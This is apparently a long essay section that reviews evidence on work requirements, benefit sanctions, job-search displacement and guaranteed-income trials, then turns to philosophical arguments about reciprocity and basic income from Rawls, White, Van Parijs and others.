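A newer Census Bureau working paper, *Screening Out the Needy* (2026), estimates a much smaller fall in participation, 7 per cent, across five states. It finds no increase in work, and more exits among people with low incomes. The size of the fall probably depends on which people a study counts and how strictly each state enforces the rule. Even *SNAP and Employment*, a review from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes a fall in participation as the more consistent finding and is more cautious about employment.

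### Sanctions and the Dutch trials

The European evidence is more favourable to conditions, at least in the short term. *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions* (2022), by Serena Pattaro and colleagues, reviewed 94 quantitative studies from rich countries. Studies of the labour market consistently found that sanctions raised employment. In the longer term, however, people had worse and less stable jobs, and more of them left the labour force. Other studies linked sanctions to material hardship and poor health, but most of these were not experiments, and people already in difficulty may be more likely to break the rules.

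A Swiss study by Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours (2013) examined job centres that warn people before cutting their benefits. Both the warning and the cut made people find jobs faster, but the jobs paid less, and after a cut they also ended sooner. On balance, sanctions lowered people's later income. People who are running out of money take the first job they can get, as sanctions intend, but that job is often not the best one available. An analysis released by the British government in 2023 found that after a sanction the average Universal Credit claimant moved into payroll work more slowly and earned less.

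Between late 2017 and 2019, Utrecht, Groningen, Tilburg and several other Dutch cities tested lifting conditions for people already on social assistance, the benefit of last resort. They randomly assigned volunteers to different rules. One group no longer had to look for work, another received more intensive help, and in some cities a third could keep more of what it earned. The rest stayed under the normal rules.

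The government's economic research institute, the CPB, evaluated the trials in 2020. People excused from the job search left social assistance for work about as often as people under the normal rules. But with only 200 people in each group and about 15 per cent of them finding work, a difference of less than seven percentage points could be chance. The volunteers may also have been unusually motivated, and national rules required the cities to check after six and twelve months whether people had made some effort to find work. The trials are good evidence that lifting conditions does not cause a collapse in job finding among long-term claimants, but they cannot rule out a modest fall. They also provide little evidence about people who might claim only if there were no conditions.

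| | Employment | Benefit receipt | Hardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| US welfare-to-work, 1990s | Higher, but mostly gone after five years | 2 to 6 fewer months on welfare | Incomes about the same |
| Arkansas Medicaid | No significant change | More people uninsured | More medical debt and delayed care |
| Virginia SNAP | No significant change | 23 points lower after 18 months | Homeless people lost most |
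| Sanctions in rich countries | Faster job finding, worse jobs later | Faster exits | Probably higher |
| Dutch trials without conditions | No clear change | No clear change | Few clear changes |

The American tests of work requirements in Medicaid and SNAP did not take place during high unemployment. Arkansas's unemployment rate was 3.7 per cent or lower while its rule applied, according to Brookings' *How would implementing an Arkansas-style work requirement affect Medicaid enrollment?* Gray and colleagues left out of their SNAP study 23 Virginia counties where the rule had been suspended again because of high unemployment. A shortage of jobs is therefore a poor explanation for why these rules failed to raise employment. Most of the people affected were already working or faced obstacles, such as homelessness, that a reporting deadline does not remove.

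### Searching harder when jobs are scarce

Job scarcity matters most for conditions that do make people search harder. Suppose there are 100 people looking for work, and each of them applies for one vacancy at random. Employers fill every vacancy that has at least one applicant. With $V$ vacancies and $a$ applications from each person, the expected number of vacancies with an applicant is

$$V\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{100a}\right).$$

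Now suppose a stricter rule makes everyone send two applications instead of one.

| | 90 vacancies | 40 vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies with an applicant, one application each | 60.6 | 36.8 |
| Vacancies with an applicant, two applications each | 80.4 | 39.7 |
| Most that the stricter rule can add | 19.8 | 2.9 |

When there are 90 vacancies, many go unfilled because nobody happens to apply, and the stricter rule can add as many as 20 jobs. When there are 40, almost every vacancy already has an applicant, and the rule adds at most 3. At least 60 people then remain without work however hard they search, and sanctions punish them for a shortage they cannot fix.

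Each person still gains from searching harder, so scarcity is hard to see from a job centre. If there are 40 vacancies and everyone else sends one application, a person who sends two raises their chance of a job from about 37 to 60 per cent. Only about a fifth of that gain comes from filling vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty, and the rest comes at the expense of other applicants. With 90 vacancies, more than half of the gain is new employment.

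This example holds the number of vacancies fixed. In conventional economic models of job search, employers create more jobs when more people apply, so keener searchers displace others only briefly. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested this in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They studied a programme that offered young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months a private adviser, who met them about once a week. Most of the adviser's fee depended on the client finding a job of at least six months and keeping it.

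An ordinary trial would compare people with and without the offer in the same town. If a client takes a job that a neighbour would otherwise have got, that comparison counts the job twice, as a gain for the client and as a loss for the neighbour. To avoid this, the researchers first randomly assigned 235 local areas to have 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible people get the offer, then randomly chose who would get it within each area.

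Eight months later, among people who were jobless at the start, those with the offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without it in the same areas. But those without the offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas with no programme. Nearly all of the apparent gain was therefore offset by losses among other job seekers. For every 1,000 people who took part, the estimates imply that 36 found stable jobs because of the programme and 48 others missed out. These figures are imprecise, and the true net effect could be zero or slightly positive. By twelve months, the participants' advantage had disappeared.

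Crépon and colleagues found that displacement was concentrated where jobs were scarcest. In depressed areas after the 2008 recession began, where unemployment was around 11 per cent, participants' chances of stable work rose by 14.5 percentage points and those of other eligible people fell by 7.7. Elsewhere, participants gained 3.6 points, with no significant loss for others. Advisers help people more when jobs are scarce, but mostly by moving them ahead of other job seekers.

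The French programme was voluntary and offered help, so it is only indirect evidence about compulsory search. The results also come mainly from men. Elsewhere, a Danish trial found hints of substantial displacement, while an evaluation of Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people found no significant sign of it. But if compulsion works by making people apply for more jobs, it should displace other jobseekers in the same way.

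Benefits can also be too low when jobs are scarce. In Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018), in *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, the best replacement rate, which is roughly the share of lost pay that benefits make up, is

$$R = R_0 + \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^M}{\varepsilon^m}\right)E.$$

Here $R_0$ is the rate that best balances protecting people with encouraging them to search, if the benefit doesn't affect how easy jobs are to find. When benefits rise, $\varepsilon^m$ measures the increase in unemployment from people searching less, and $\varepsilon^M$ measures the total increase after competition for jobs has adjusted. If others fill the openings left by people who search less, $\varepsilon^M$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^m$. For example, if less searching alone would raise unemployment by 10 but the total rise is 6, the bracket is 0.4.

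The term $E$ is the value to society of making jobs easier to find. It is positive in a slump, when unemployment is costly and firms recruit easily, and negative in a boom, when firms spend a lot on recruiting. Landais and colleagues calculate that benefits should replace about 33 per cent of pay in a boom and 50 per cent in a slump. If the two measures of unemployment are equal, the best rate does not vary with the economy. If $\varepsilon^M$ is larger, benefits should be lower in slumps. $\varepsilon^M$ could be larger if higher benefits let workers bargain for higher wages and firms then hired less.

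The formula concerns benefit levels, but its reasoning extends to search rules, because low benefits and strict rules are both usually meant to make people search. If extra searching adds few jobs in a slump, strict rules are less useful then too. The same would apply to a lasting shortage of vacancies caused by automation, unless employers responded to extra applicants by creating jobs.

### The case for requiring work

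The political scientist Lawrence Mead gave the best-known defence of work requirements in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) and *The New Politics of Poverty* (1992). He argued that a lack of jobs explains little of why poor Americans don't work, since low-paid jobs were available and immigrants were taking them. In his view, training or better incentives were not enough, and the government also had to expect people to work and enforce that expectation.

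Some of the evidence supports Mead. The two welfare-to-work programmes with weak enforcement had no significant effect on employment, while the nine with strict enforcement did. Enforcement levels were not assigned at random, so other differences between cities may have contributed, but the European findings on sanctions also suggest that enforcement raises employment. Most control group members also found some work on their own, so jobs did exist, but this counts against Mead too, because it means that most people did not need compulsion to take one.

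Defenders could argue that trials miss the main benefit of work requirements. If a strict rule changes what a whole community expects, people in the control group will also work more, and the trial will show no difference. After the US reformed welfare in 1996, the number of families on cash aid fell by more than half and many more single mothers took jobs. But the economy was booming, and Congress had recently made wage top-ups for low-paid parents much more generous, which also drew mothers into work. The reform probably contributed, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

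Supporters of the current American rules rely less on the argument that the rules raise employment. Their case is partly about fairness, since they want to keep benefits from people they think do not deserve them, and partly about saving about 300 billion dollars over ten years. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a conservative research group, argues that a work requirement could make Medicaid more affordable and return it to the most vulnerable patients. The rules will save money because fewer people will have coverage, but it is doubtful that the most vulnerable will keep theirs. In Virginia, the SNAP work requirement mostly spared people with a record of disability, as supporters would want, but it removed homeless people and people without earnings at a higher rate than others.

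The programmes that raised employment most combined checks with practical help. Portland's staff ran job clubs, paid for courses, looked for openings and advised people to hold out for better wages. Job-first programmes cost about 3,000 dollars more per person over five years, in 1999 prices, than leaving people to find work on their own. Under the Medicaid rule, CMS requires states to identify the people affected, notify them, verify their hours and report the results, but its list of state duties does not include helping them find jobs.

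## Trials of cash paid without a work condition

If a government dropped its work conditions while the economy still needed workers, the main loss would be the work that people stopped doing. Extra money tends to reduce work because people have less need to earn (the income effect), and a payment that shrinks as earnings rise also makes each hour of work less rewarding (the substitution effect). Since 1968, researchers have been measuring how much less people work as a result.

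### Payments that shrink as earnings rise

A negative income tax guarantees a family a minimum income and withdraws part of it as the family earns more. With a guarantee of 1,000 dollars a month and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, a family that earns 800 dollars receives 600 and has 1,400 in all. A country that kept its benefits for the poor but abolished the work test would have a similar system, so trials of this design are the most directly relevant to step 3.

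Between 1968 and 1982, American researchers tested cash payments without a work condition in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. Canada ran a similar experiment in Manitoba. The New Jersey experiment paid families for three years, starting with 1,216 people and ending with 983, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024). The rural experiment started with 809 people and ended with 729.

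In 1985 the economist Philip Robins combined results from the four American experiments to estimate the effects of a guaranteed income at the poverty line with a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent. Husbands worked 89 fewer hours a year (5 per cent), wives 117 fewer (21 per cent) and single mothers 123 fewer (13 per cent). The percentage for wives is high partly because they already worked few paid hours. Results varied widely between places. *The negative income tax* (1981), an official review, gives reductions of 1 to 8 per cent for husbands and from almost nothing to 55 per cent for wives, though the 55 per cent figure may be a fluke.

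People drew conflicting conclusions even from the same data. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials related to welfare research and experimentation* (1978) quotes both the government's summary of the New Jersey experiment, which called the changes "generally quite small", and John Cogan of the Rand Corporation, who saw a substantial reduction in work.

In a re-analysis of the experiments, *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, Riddell and Riddell (2021) concluded that random assignment had failed in Gary and Seattle, so the groups there were not comparable from the start. In Denver and Manitoba, single parents who were on welfare before the experiment worked more under the negative income tax, probably because ordinary welfare had taken away more of what they earned. A second paper by Riddell and Riddell estimated that work fell much more in New Jersey, Denver and Manitoba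 than the usual consensus holds. It also found that people in Manitoba became happier and did more at home and with others.

A government cannot remove the substitution effect cheaply. With a guarantee of 1,000 dollars and a withdrawal rate of 50 per cent, payments stop once earnings reach 2,000 dollars. A withdrawal rate of 25 per cent lets recipients keep more of each dollar they earn, but payments then continue until earnings reach 4,000 dollars, so many more working families have a reason to cut their hours. Munnell reports in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* that Gary Burtless found this conflict when he simulated national schemes.

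### Payments that people keep when they find work

Finland ran a trial that increased the financial gain from working and removed the duty to look for work. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) evaluates the trial. The state randomly chose 2,000 people on the minimum unemployment benefit and paid them 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018. Participation was compulsory. The payment was about as large as the benefit after tax, so people without work were no better off, but they kept the payment if they found a job.

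The gain from working was large. Someone on ordinary benefits who took a job at 2,000 euros a month lost about 66 per cent of the pay to taxes and reduced benefits, and so gained about 690 euros. A person with the basic income lost 43 per cent and gained about 1,150. VATT, in *The Finnish basic income experiment*, its summary of the study, calls this a bigger improvement than any realistic national policy could offer. (VATT is the Finnish government's economic research institute.)

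In the first year of Finland's trial, the 2,000 recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group's average of 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more. But on 1 January 2018 Finland tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, and the reform affected the two groups differently, so the 6.6 days are the combined effect of the payments and the reform.

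The result may combine two opposite effects, with better incentives raising employment by about as much as lifting the search duty lowered it. Verho and colleagues think lifting the duty mattered little, since most recipients kept using employment services voluntarily. They had a financial reason to, because people in training and work programmes received a supplement.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) studied 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of up to three times the poverty line. Two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, 1,000 dollars a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received 50 dollars a month. Participants' households had averaged about 29,900 dollars a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per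 cent.

Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group, and their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower, at about 59 per cent compared with 63. Partners cut their hours by about as much as recipients did. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, which counts against the hope that cash lets people hold out for better ones.

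The estimated fall in employment is 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone, 6.6 using employers' reports to the state, and 4.1 using both. The employers' reports miss some contract and gig work. Digital Government Hub's *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* records that an early version of the study put the fall at about 2 points, so people who quote "2 per cent" are using a superseded figure.

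In Germany, the charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid people 1,200 euros a month for three years from June 2021. About 140,000 private donors financed the project, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 107 recipients with 1,580 people who received nothing. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone and had monthly incomes between 1,100 and 2,600 euros. The two groups' employment rates differed by 0.3 percentage points, and the margin of error excludes effects larger than about 5 points in either direction. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and some moved from full-time to part-time jobs, but these changes could be due to chance.

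The estimated fall in weekly hours is the same in the German and American trials, though the press has often contrasted their results. Only the American trial, which had nine times as many recipients, was large enough to detect a change of that size. The difference in employment is also less clear than it looks, because a fall of 4.1 points lies within the German margin of error.

### A payment to a whole state

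Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. The dividend has usually been more than $1,000 since 1996 and reached $2,072 in 2015. The average family gets about $3,900 a year. Because nearly everyone gets the money, Alaska has no untreated group for comparison.

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states, chosen to match its employment and industries before the dividend began. Afterwards, Alaska's employment rate was 0.1 percentage points higher than that average, which is effectively no change, but the share of Alaskans in part-time work was 1.8 points higher.

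Jones and Marinescu think that two effects cancelled out. From a study of Swedish lottery winners, they calculate that the extra income alone should have cut Alaska's employment rate by 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans spend the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more people, and estimates of how many jobs local spending creates imply a gain of 1.0 points. The expected net fall is therefore 0.7 points, close to the zero they found. Employment seems to have fallen in industries that sell outside the state but not in those that serve local customers. This fits their explanation, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

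The extra part-time jobs could reflect people cutting back from full-time work, people starting to work a few hours, or both. Any change in Alaska that the substitute did not share, such as a swing in the oil industry, could distort the comparison.

### Why most American pilots show little

Dozens of American cities have run trials, many with federal pandemic money. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 trials between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 had both random assignment and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points in those 30 trials, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four largest, which include the Texas and Illinois trial.

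The small pilots could not have detected a fall of that size. Half of them had 151 recipients or fewer. If a trial compares 150 recipients with 175 other people and about half of each group works, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The pilots' results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. The average pilot also lost 37 per cent of its participants, and the largest pilot, in Los Angeles, lost 55 per cent. If recipients who found work were more willing to answer the final survey than those who did not, the pilot would show a gain in employment that had not happened.

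The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from the same pilots that cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some of the early pilots. The paper reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of programmes, but the programmes it counts include some with no randomly chosen control group. Simple before-and-after comparisons can be badly misleading because unemployed people tend to find jobs over time. According to the American Economic Association, this is why the control group's employment rate rose from 8 to 18 per cent in the first year of the Finnish trial. Without that group, basic income would have appeared to more than double employment.

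Corinth and Mayhew work at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, but they are also cautious about the negative figure. The trials overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, when households were receiving stimulus payments and prices were rising fast. There were also only four trials, and the one in Los Angeles, which had more recipients than the other three combined, lost over half its sample.

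### The effects on one scale

The table shows the change in one adult's weekly hours of work for each 1,000 dollars a month that the household received. The conversions are rough. Under the negative income tax that Robins considered, a family of four earning exactly the poverty line would have received about 1,150 dollars a month in 2022 prices, and a single mother with two children about 960. The German payment of 1,200 euros was worth about 1,300 dollars at the exchange rates of the time.

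| | Length of payments | Change in weekly hours | Per 1,000 dollars a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax, husbands | Mostly 3 to 5 years | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| US negative income tax, wives | Mostly 3 to 5 years | −2.3 | −1.9 |
| US negative income tax, single mothers | Mostly 3 to 5 years | −2.4 | −2.5 |
| Texas and Illinois | 3 years | −1.3 | −1.4 (±1.3) |
| Germany | 3 years | −1.3 | −1.0 (±1.5) |
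| Alaska | Permanent | −0.4 to +0.4 | −1.1 to +1.1 |
| Finland | 2 years | About +0.2 | Not comparable |

The range for Alaska depends on what the extra part-time workers did before. If they all cut their hours from 40 a week to 20, the average adult worked 0.4 hours a week less. If none of them had worked before, the average adult worked 0.4 hours a week more. Finland has no figure in the last column because the payment only replaced a benefit of the same size.

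The estimates are close even though half a century separates some of them, and the differences have plausible explanations. The negative income tax reduced the reward for each hour worked as well as adding income, which would explain why it had the largest effects. Married women in the 1970s were often second earners and could stop working more easily than a German who lives alone. In Alaska, local spending probably created some work. In Finland, most recipients had no working hours to cut.

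A household's total working hours matter more for the economy than one person's. In Texas and Illinois, recipients and their partners cut their combined work by 2.5 hours a week, although only a third of recipients lived with a partner. Trials that record only the recipient's work miss part of the effect.

### What the trials leave out

All these trials except Alaska's were temporary, and few people give up a good job for three years of payments, so the trials may understate the effect of a permanent income. The understatement is probably smaller than the standard theory suggests. People in Texas and Illinois spent nearly all the money as it came, or used it to work less, while the theory predicts that they would save about 90 per cent and spend only about 95 dollars a month during the trial. But American lottery winners, whose money can last for decades, cut their earnings by 52 cents for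 each extra dollar of unearned income, in a study that Corinth and Mayhew cite. Winners tend to be better off than the people in trials, though, and in Texas and Illinois too, people with higher incomes cut their work more.

A temporary payment can also exaggerate the effect on work. A parent who wants a year at home with a baby has a reason to take it while the money lasts, whereas a permanent payment would let them take it at any time. A negative income tax strengthens this reason because work pays less during the trial than it will afterwards.

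Most trials pay a few hundred people in a large city, so they miss the jobs that arise when a whole town has more to spend, as in Alaska. This makes them overstate the fall in work. But they also miss changes in customs about work. If many of someone's friends stopped working on Fridays, taking Friday off would be more enjoyable and less embarrassing, and a national scheme would then reduce work more than any trial has.

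Wages do not adjust in a small trial, but they could under a national payment. Suppose the payment made people want to work 5 per cent fewer hours at current wages. Employers would have to raise pay to fill their vacancies, and higher pay would draw some people back. If a 1 per cent rise in pay makes employers want 0.5 per cent fewer hours and workers offer 0.25 per cent more, pay would rise by about 7 per cent and hours would fall by only about 3 per cent. Kasy and Lehner, in *Welfare for the 21st century*, also expect a basic income to strengthen workers in bargaining, because workers could afford to refuse a bad offer. But prices, especially rents, might also rise. The payment would then buy less, and people would have less reason to reduce their hours.

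Outside donors or governments funded these trials, and Alaska funds its payments from investment returns, so nobody taking part paid higher taxes to finance them. A national scheme would tax most workers more heavily, which would reduce the reward for work, so in this respect the loss of labour would be larger than in the trials.

The amount matters too. In Dallas or Chicago, 1,000 dollars a month is not enough to live on. The German payment was closer to a frugal single person's budget, but it went to people who already had work and had chosen to apply, as two million did. Young workers without children may also respond differently from parents or people near retirement.

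No trial took place where jobs had become permanently scarce. The recent ones in the United States and Germany ran mostly while employers were struggling to hire. When jobs are scarce, each person who leaves work frees a job for someone else who wants one, the reverse of the displacement found in France. A trial would then record the jobs that recipients left but miss those that their neighbours gained, and so overstate the loss to the economy. If scarcity also pushed wages down, work would become less attractive compared with a fixed payment, and more people might leave. But each departure would reduce output only slightly, since low wages would mean that an extra worker added little.

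### What the results count against

Critics of basic income have predicted that many people would stop working. The Frankfurt School, the business school where one of the German researchers teaches, mentions forecasts that employment would fall by up to 27 per cent. The German trial found almost no fall, though it could easily have detected one a quarter of that size, and the Texas and Illinois trial found a fall of about 6 or 7 per cent. Most people who receive an income without conditions keep working, at least for a few years and at these amounts.

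The trials also count against the claim that cash doesn't reduce work. Employment and hours both fell in the best-measured American trial, and the negative income tax experiments found reductions in work for nearly every group. The small pilots with favourable average results are too imprecise to outweigh this evidence. Defenders of unconditional income therefore have to argue that its benefits justify the lost work. Vivalt and colleagues provide part of that argument, since recipients chose time off over extra money and evidently valued it more.

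Recipients in Texas and Illinois cut their hours by about 5 per cent. If every American worker did the same, output would fall by roughly 5 per cent, which is about two years of growth in output per hour at the recent rate of 2.3 per cent. The country could absorb that even without further automation, if higher taxes did not reduce work much more. The shorter hours would still be a real loss in jobs such as nursing and elderly care, where employers already struggle to find staff and output per hour hardly grows.

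## Moral arguments about asking for work in return for income

People may owe one another a contribution even when the economy could manage without it, so a large fall in the number of workers employers need would not necessarily mean that benefits should be unconditional. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that the least productive people should stop working first, but they reach this conclusion by adding up everyone's welfare. Many defenders of work conditions care less about the total than about whether some people take advantage of others.

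### The duty to do one's bit

Philosophers usually discuss this question with the example of a surfer. John Rawls, whose theory of justice requires society to make its worst-off members as well off as possible, had to decide whether someone who surfs all day and earns nothing is one of the worst off. In passages reprinted in the anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013), Rawls suggests counting leisure as part of a person's share. If the standard working day is eight hours, a worker has 16 hours free and the surfer has 24. Rawls treats the extra eight hours as worth as much as the income and other advantages of the worst-off full-time worker, and concludes that surfers must support themselves.

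Rawls stipulated, without argument, that the surfer's extra leisure is worth as much as a worker's whole income. This becomes harder to accept as the working day gets shorter. If machines cut the standard day to two hours, the surfer would have only two more hours of leisure than a worker, and it would be odd to value them as highly as the worker's whole income.

In the 1980s the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to an unconditional grant, arguing that it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labour of others and that most workers would see the grant as exploitation. In 1997 the Oxford political theorist Stuart White turned this objection into a principle of reciprocity, which holds that people who willingly enjoy the benefits of social cooperation should make a productive contribution if they can. White asks only that people do their bit, measured in hours of useful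 work and adjusted for how demanding the work is and for any handicap. He does not ask them to put in as much as they take out, since that would punish those with few marketable skills. A cleaner and a surgeon who work equally long and hard have both done their bit, though the surgeon's work sells for far more.

In *Should parasites own a share of paradise?*, Allègre (2024) connects reciprocity with Immanuel Kant's test that people should act only on rules that everyone could follow. Living off other people's work fails this test because not everyone can do it. The political theorist Robert van der Veen has replied that a basic income set at a sustainable level would be too low to tempt everyone to stop working. That may be true, but it shows only that the scheme would survive, whereas Elster objected that it would be unfair. Full automation would answer Kant's test better, because if machines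 produced everything, everyone could stop working and still eat.

Allègre reports that in the World Values Survey an average of 70 per cent of respondents across 79 countries agreed that work is an obligation to society, and that the share was below half in only five. But respondents were not asked whether the obligation still holds where there are too few jobs.

### When there is no suitable work

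Rawls attached a condition to his remark about surfers: society must make sure that "opportunities for fruitful work are generally available". White goes further in a 2012 essay on a University of Oxford politics blog, arguing that the duty to work must depend on how a society treats the people it asks to work, since nobody thinks that slaves have such a duty. On this view, people owe a contribution only if they have fair opportunities and fair pay.

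If 100 people want work and there are 60 jobs, reciprocity can at most require the other 40 to be willing to work. A government might still make them apply for jobs to prove they are willing. But if an application only helps one person get a job that another applicant would have got, as mostly happened in the depressed areas of the French trial, it produces nothing that taxpayers could regard as a return for their money.

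The available jobs may also be unsuitable. *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (Boncheva, 2023) describes a case, which White borrowed from the philosopher Tommie Shelby, in which society has denied people a decent education, so they can get only jobs that pay less than they need to live on. A work condition adds to this injustice by forcing them to take those jobs, which gives employers less reason to improve the pay.

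Someone can also believe that people have a duty to contribute without believing that the state should cut off all support from those who don't. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has criticised guaranteed incomes for indulging "the lazy and irresponsible", but Boncheva points out that she also opposes ending all benefits for people who refuse work they could reasonably do. Anderson would leave them enough for food, housing and health care.

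Widerquist (1999), in *Reciprocity and the Guaranteed Income*, objects that governments apply the rule "no work, no food" only to people without property, since someone who owns enough land or shares can stay idle for life. The poor lost the option of living off the land when others took all of it. A homeless person in Manhattan could build a cabin and fish in the Hudson in 1500, but could not legally build even a shanty there in 2000. Widerquist concludes that society should either make property owners work too, for example through 40 hours a week of community service, or stop requiring work of anyone.

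Allègre replies that seven billion people could not live by fishing and gathering, and that compensation for lost land might be a benefit with light conditions. White accepts Widerquist's complaint about unequal treatment. The Liberal writer Leonard Hobhouse had argued a century earlier that if it is wrong to provide an idle man with bare necessities, it is much worse to keep one in luxury. White would therefore tax land and capital gains more fairly, but keep some conditions on benefits. Widerquist's argument counts strongly against a government that polices poor people and leaves rich heirs alone, but that government could also become consistent by taxing the heirs.

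### Jobs as scarce assets

The best-known reply to Rawls is *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. He thinks the state should not favour one way of life over another, and that everyone has an equal claim to wealth that no living person made, such as land, so surfers who leave their share for others to use should receive its value. Taxes on land and bequests would not raise enough for everyone to live on, so he adds jobs as a third kind of wealth.

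Employers often pay more than they have to in order to fill a post, because well-paid staff work harder and stay longer. Minimum wages and union agreements can also keep pay high. More people then want jobs than can get them, and those who have jobs receive what Van Parijs calls an employment rent, the difference between their pay and the lower pay at which there would be as many jobs as people wanting them.

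Suppose a town has 100 equally able people and 60 jobs that pay 200 dollars a day. One person would work for as little as 2 dollars a day, another for 4, and so on up to 200. All 100 want a job, so 40 go without. If pay fell to 120 dollars, only 60 people would want the 60 jobs, so 80 dollars of each job's pay is rent, or 4,800 in total. The town taxes each job by 80 dollars and divides the money equally, which gives everyone 48. People with jobs end up with 168 dollars and people without jobs have 48. Nobody without a job now wants one, because working brings in only 120 dollars more than not working.

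The town could get the same result by giving each person six-tenths of a permit to work and letting people trade. A full permit would cost 80 dollars. Someone who wants to work would buy the missing four-tenths for 32 dollars and keep 168, while someone who doesn't would sell their six-tenths for 48. This is why Van Parijs regards the payment as the price of something workers take from others, not as charity.

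The dispute starts when 20 surfers arrive who would not work even for 200 dollars. Van Parijs would divide the 4,800 dollars among all 120 people, giving them 40 each. According to a reply published by BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, the economist David Piachaud objects that this ignores the difference between voluntary and involuntary unemployment. White's deeper objection is that a job is valuable only because it gives access to what people produce together. Sharing out job rents therefore means sharing out that product, he argues, and anyone who takes a share should be willing to contribute. A review of White's book *The Civic Minimum* from the Citizen's Income Trust adds that output still requires work, even if part of the pay is a rent.

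White's rule would exclude the surfers and pay the other 100 people 48 dollars each. But the rule is hard to apply when jobs are scarce, because the obvious way to find out whether someone is willing to work is to offer them a job, and the town has no spare jobs.

Gijs Van Donselaar, a Dutch philosopher, argues against the right to sell one's share. In his example, two equally able people, Lazy and Crazy, live on an island with four plots of land. Lazy wants to farm one plot and Crazy wants to farm three. If each owns two and may lease them, Crazy has to give Lazy part of the harvest in return for a plot that Lazy would never have used. Van Donselaar calls this relation parasitic because Lazy benefits from Crazy's existence, while Crazy would be better off if Lazy did not exist. Van Parijs could answer that any equal division leaves the person who wants the most land worse off than if they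 were alone. They disagree about whether people have a claim to a share of something they don't want to use.

Allègre thinks common ownership gives a right to use something, like the residents' tennis court in a block of flats, but no right to an income from it. He adds that if the islanders discovered more land, Lazy's rent would fall, so Lazy could become poorer because the island had become richer. A right to use jobs would mean taking turns at them. In the town of 100, everyone could work three days out of five at 200 dollars, which resembles Russell's shorter day, though surgeons could not easily take turns with cleaners. *Should Surfers Own the Fruits of Paradise?* (Allègre, 2025) develops the same distinction and concludes that common ownership does not by itself justify an unconditional income.

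Automation creates another difficulty for Van Parijs. The table shows what happens to the town of 100, without the surfers, if pay stays at 200 dollars and machines take over more of the jobs.

| Jobs left | Rent per job | Total rent | Share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $80 | $4,800 | $48 |
| 50 | $100 | $5,000 | $50 |
| 30 | $140 | $4,200 | $42 |
| 10 | $180 | $1,800 | $18 |

If automation removes jobs and pay does not fall, each remaining job becomes more of a privilege, but soon there are too few jobs to support everyone else. If pay falls freely, there is no extra pay from job scarcity to share. Sharing that extra pay is therefore a useful way to fund an income for everyone when job scarcity is moderate. If machines do nearly all the work, most income goes to their owners, and the argument has to be about what those owners owe everyone else.

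### The inheritance of past knowledge

American output per hour has risen fourfold since 1950, though Americans do not work four times as hard, and most of the knowledge behind the rise came from people whom today's workers never paid. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer whose essay on basic income Widerquist and colleagues include in their anthology, guessed that at least 90 per cent of income in rich countries comes from this kind of shared inheritance. If so, high earners have less claim to keep all their wages than they may think, and a basic income looks like a dividend on an inheritance, which heirs receive without having to prove that they are looking for work.

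White accepted a version of this argument even when defending reciprocity. In one example, five people settle on an island, build machines and die, and five newcomers then find the machines. A newcomer who takes a fifth of the machines and refuses to work with the others is not living off their work, because the machines were already there. In 1997 White thought that taxing this kind of wealth would pay for only a small basic income. In *Reconsidering the Exploitation Objection to Basic Income* (2006), White gave the argument more weight. It was one of three replies that White found together made a powerful answer to the charge of exploitation, the others being that a basic income may reduce other kinds of unfairness and other failures of reciprocity. But White added that there may be other reasons of justice for keeping conditions.

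The argument is weaker for inherited knowledge than for inherited machines, because one person's use of arithmetic leaves as much for everyone else. A worker who uses it takes nothing from the surfer. Also, some of the gain since 1950 came from saving, study and research by people who are still alive. If knowledge is the common inheritance of humanity, Americans have no better claim to the dividend than anyone else, which would call for a worldwide payment.

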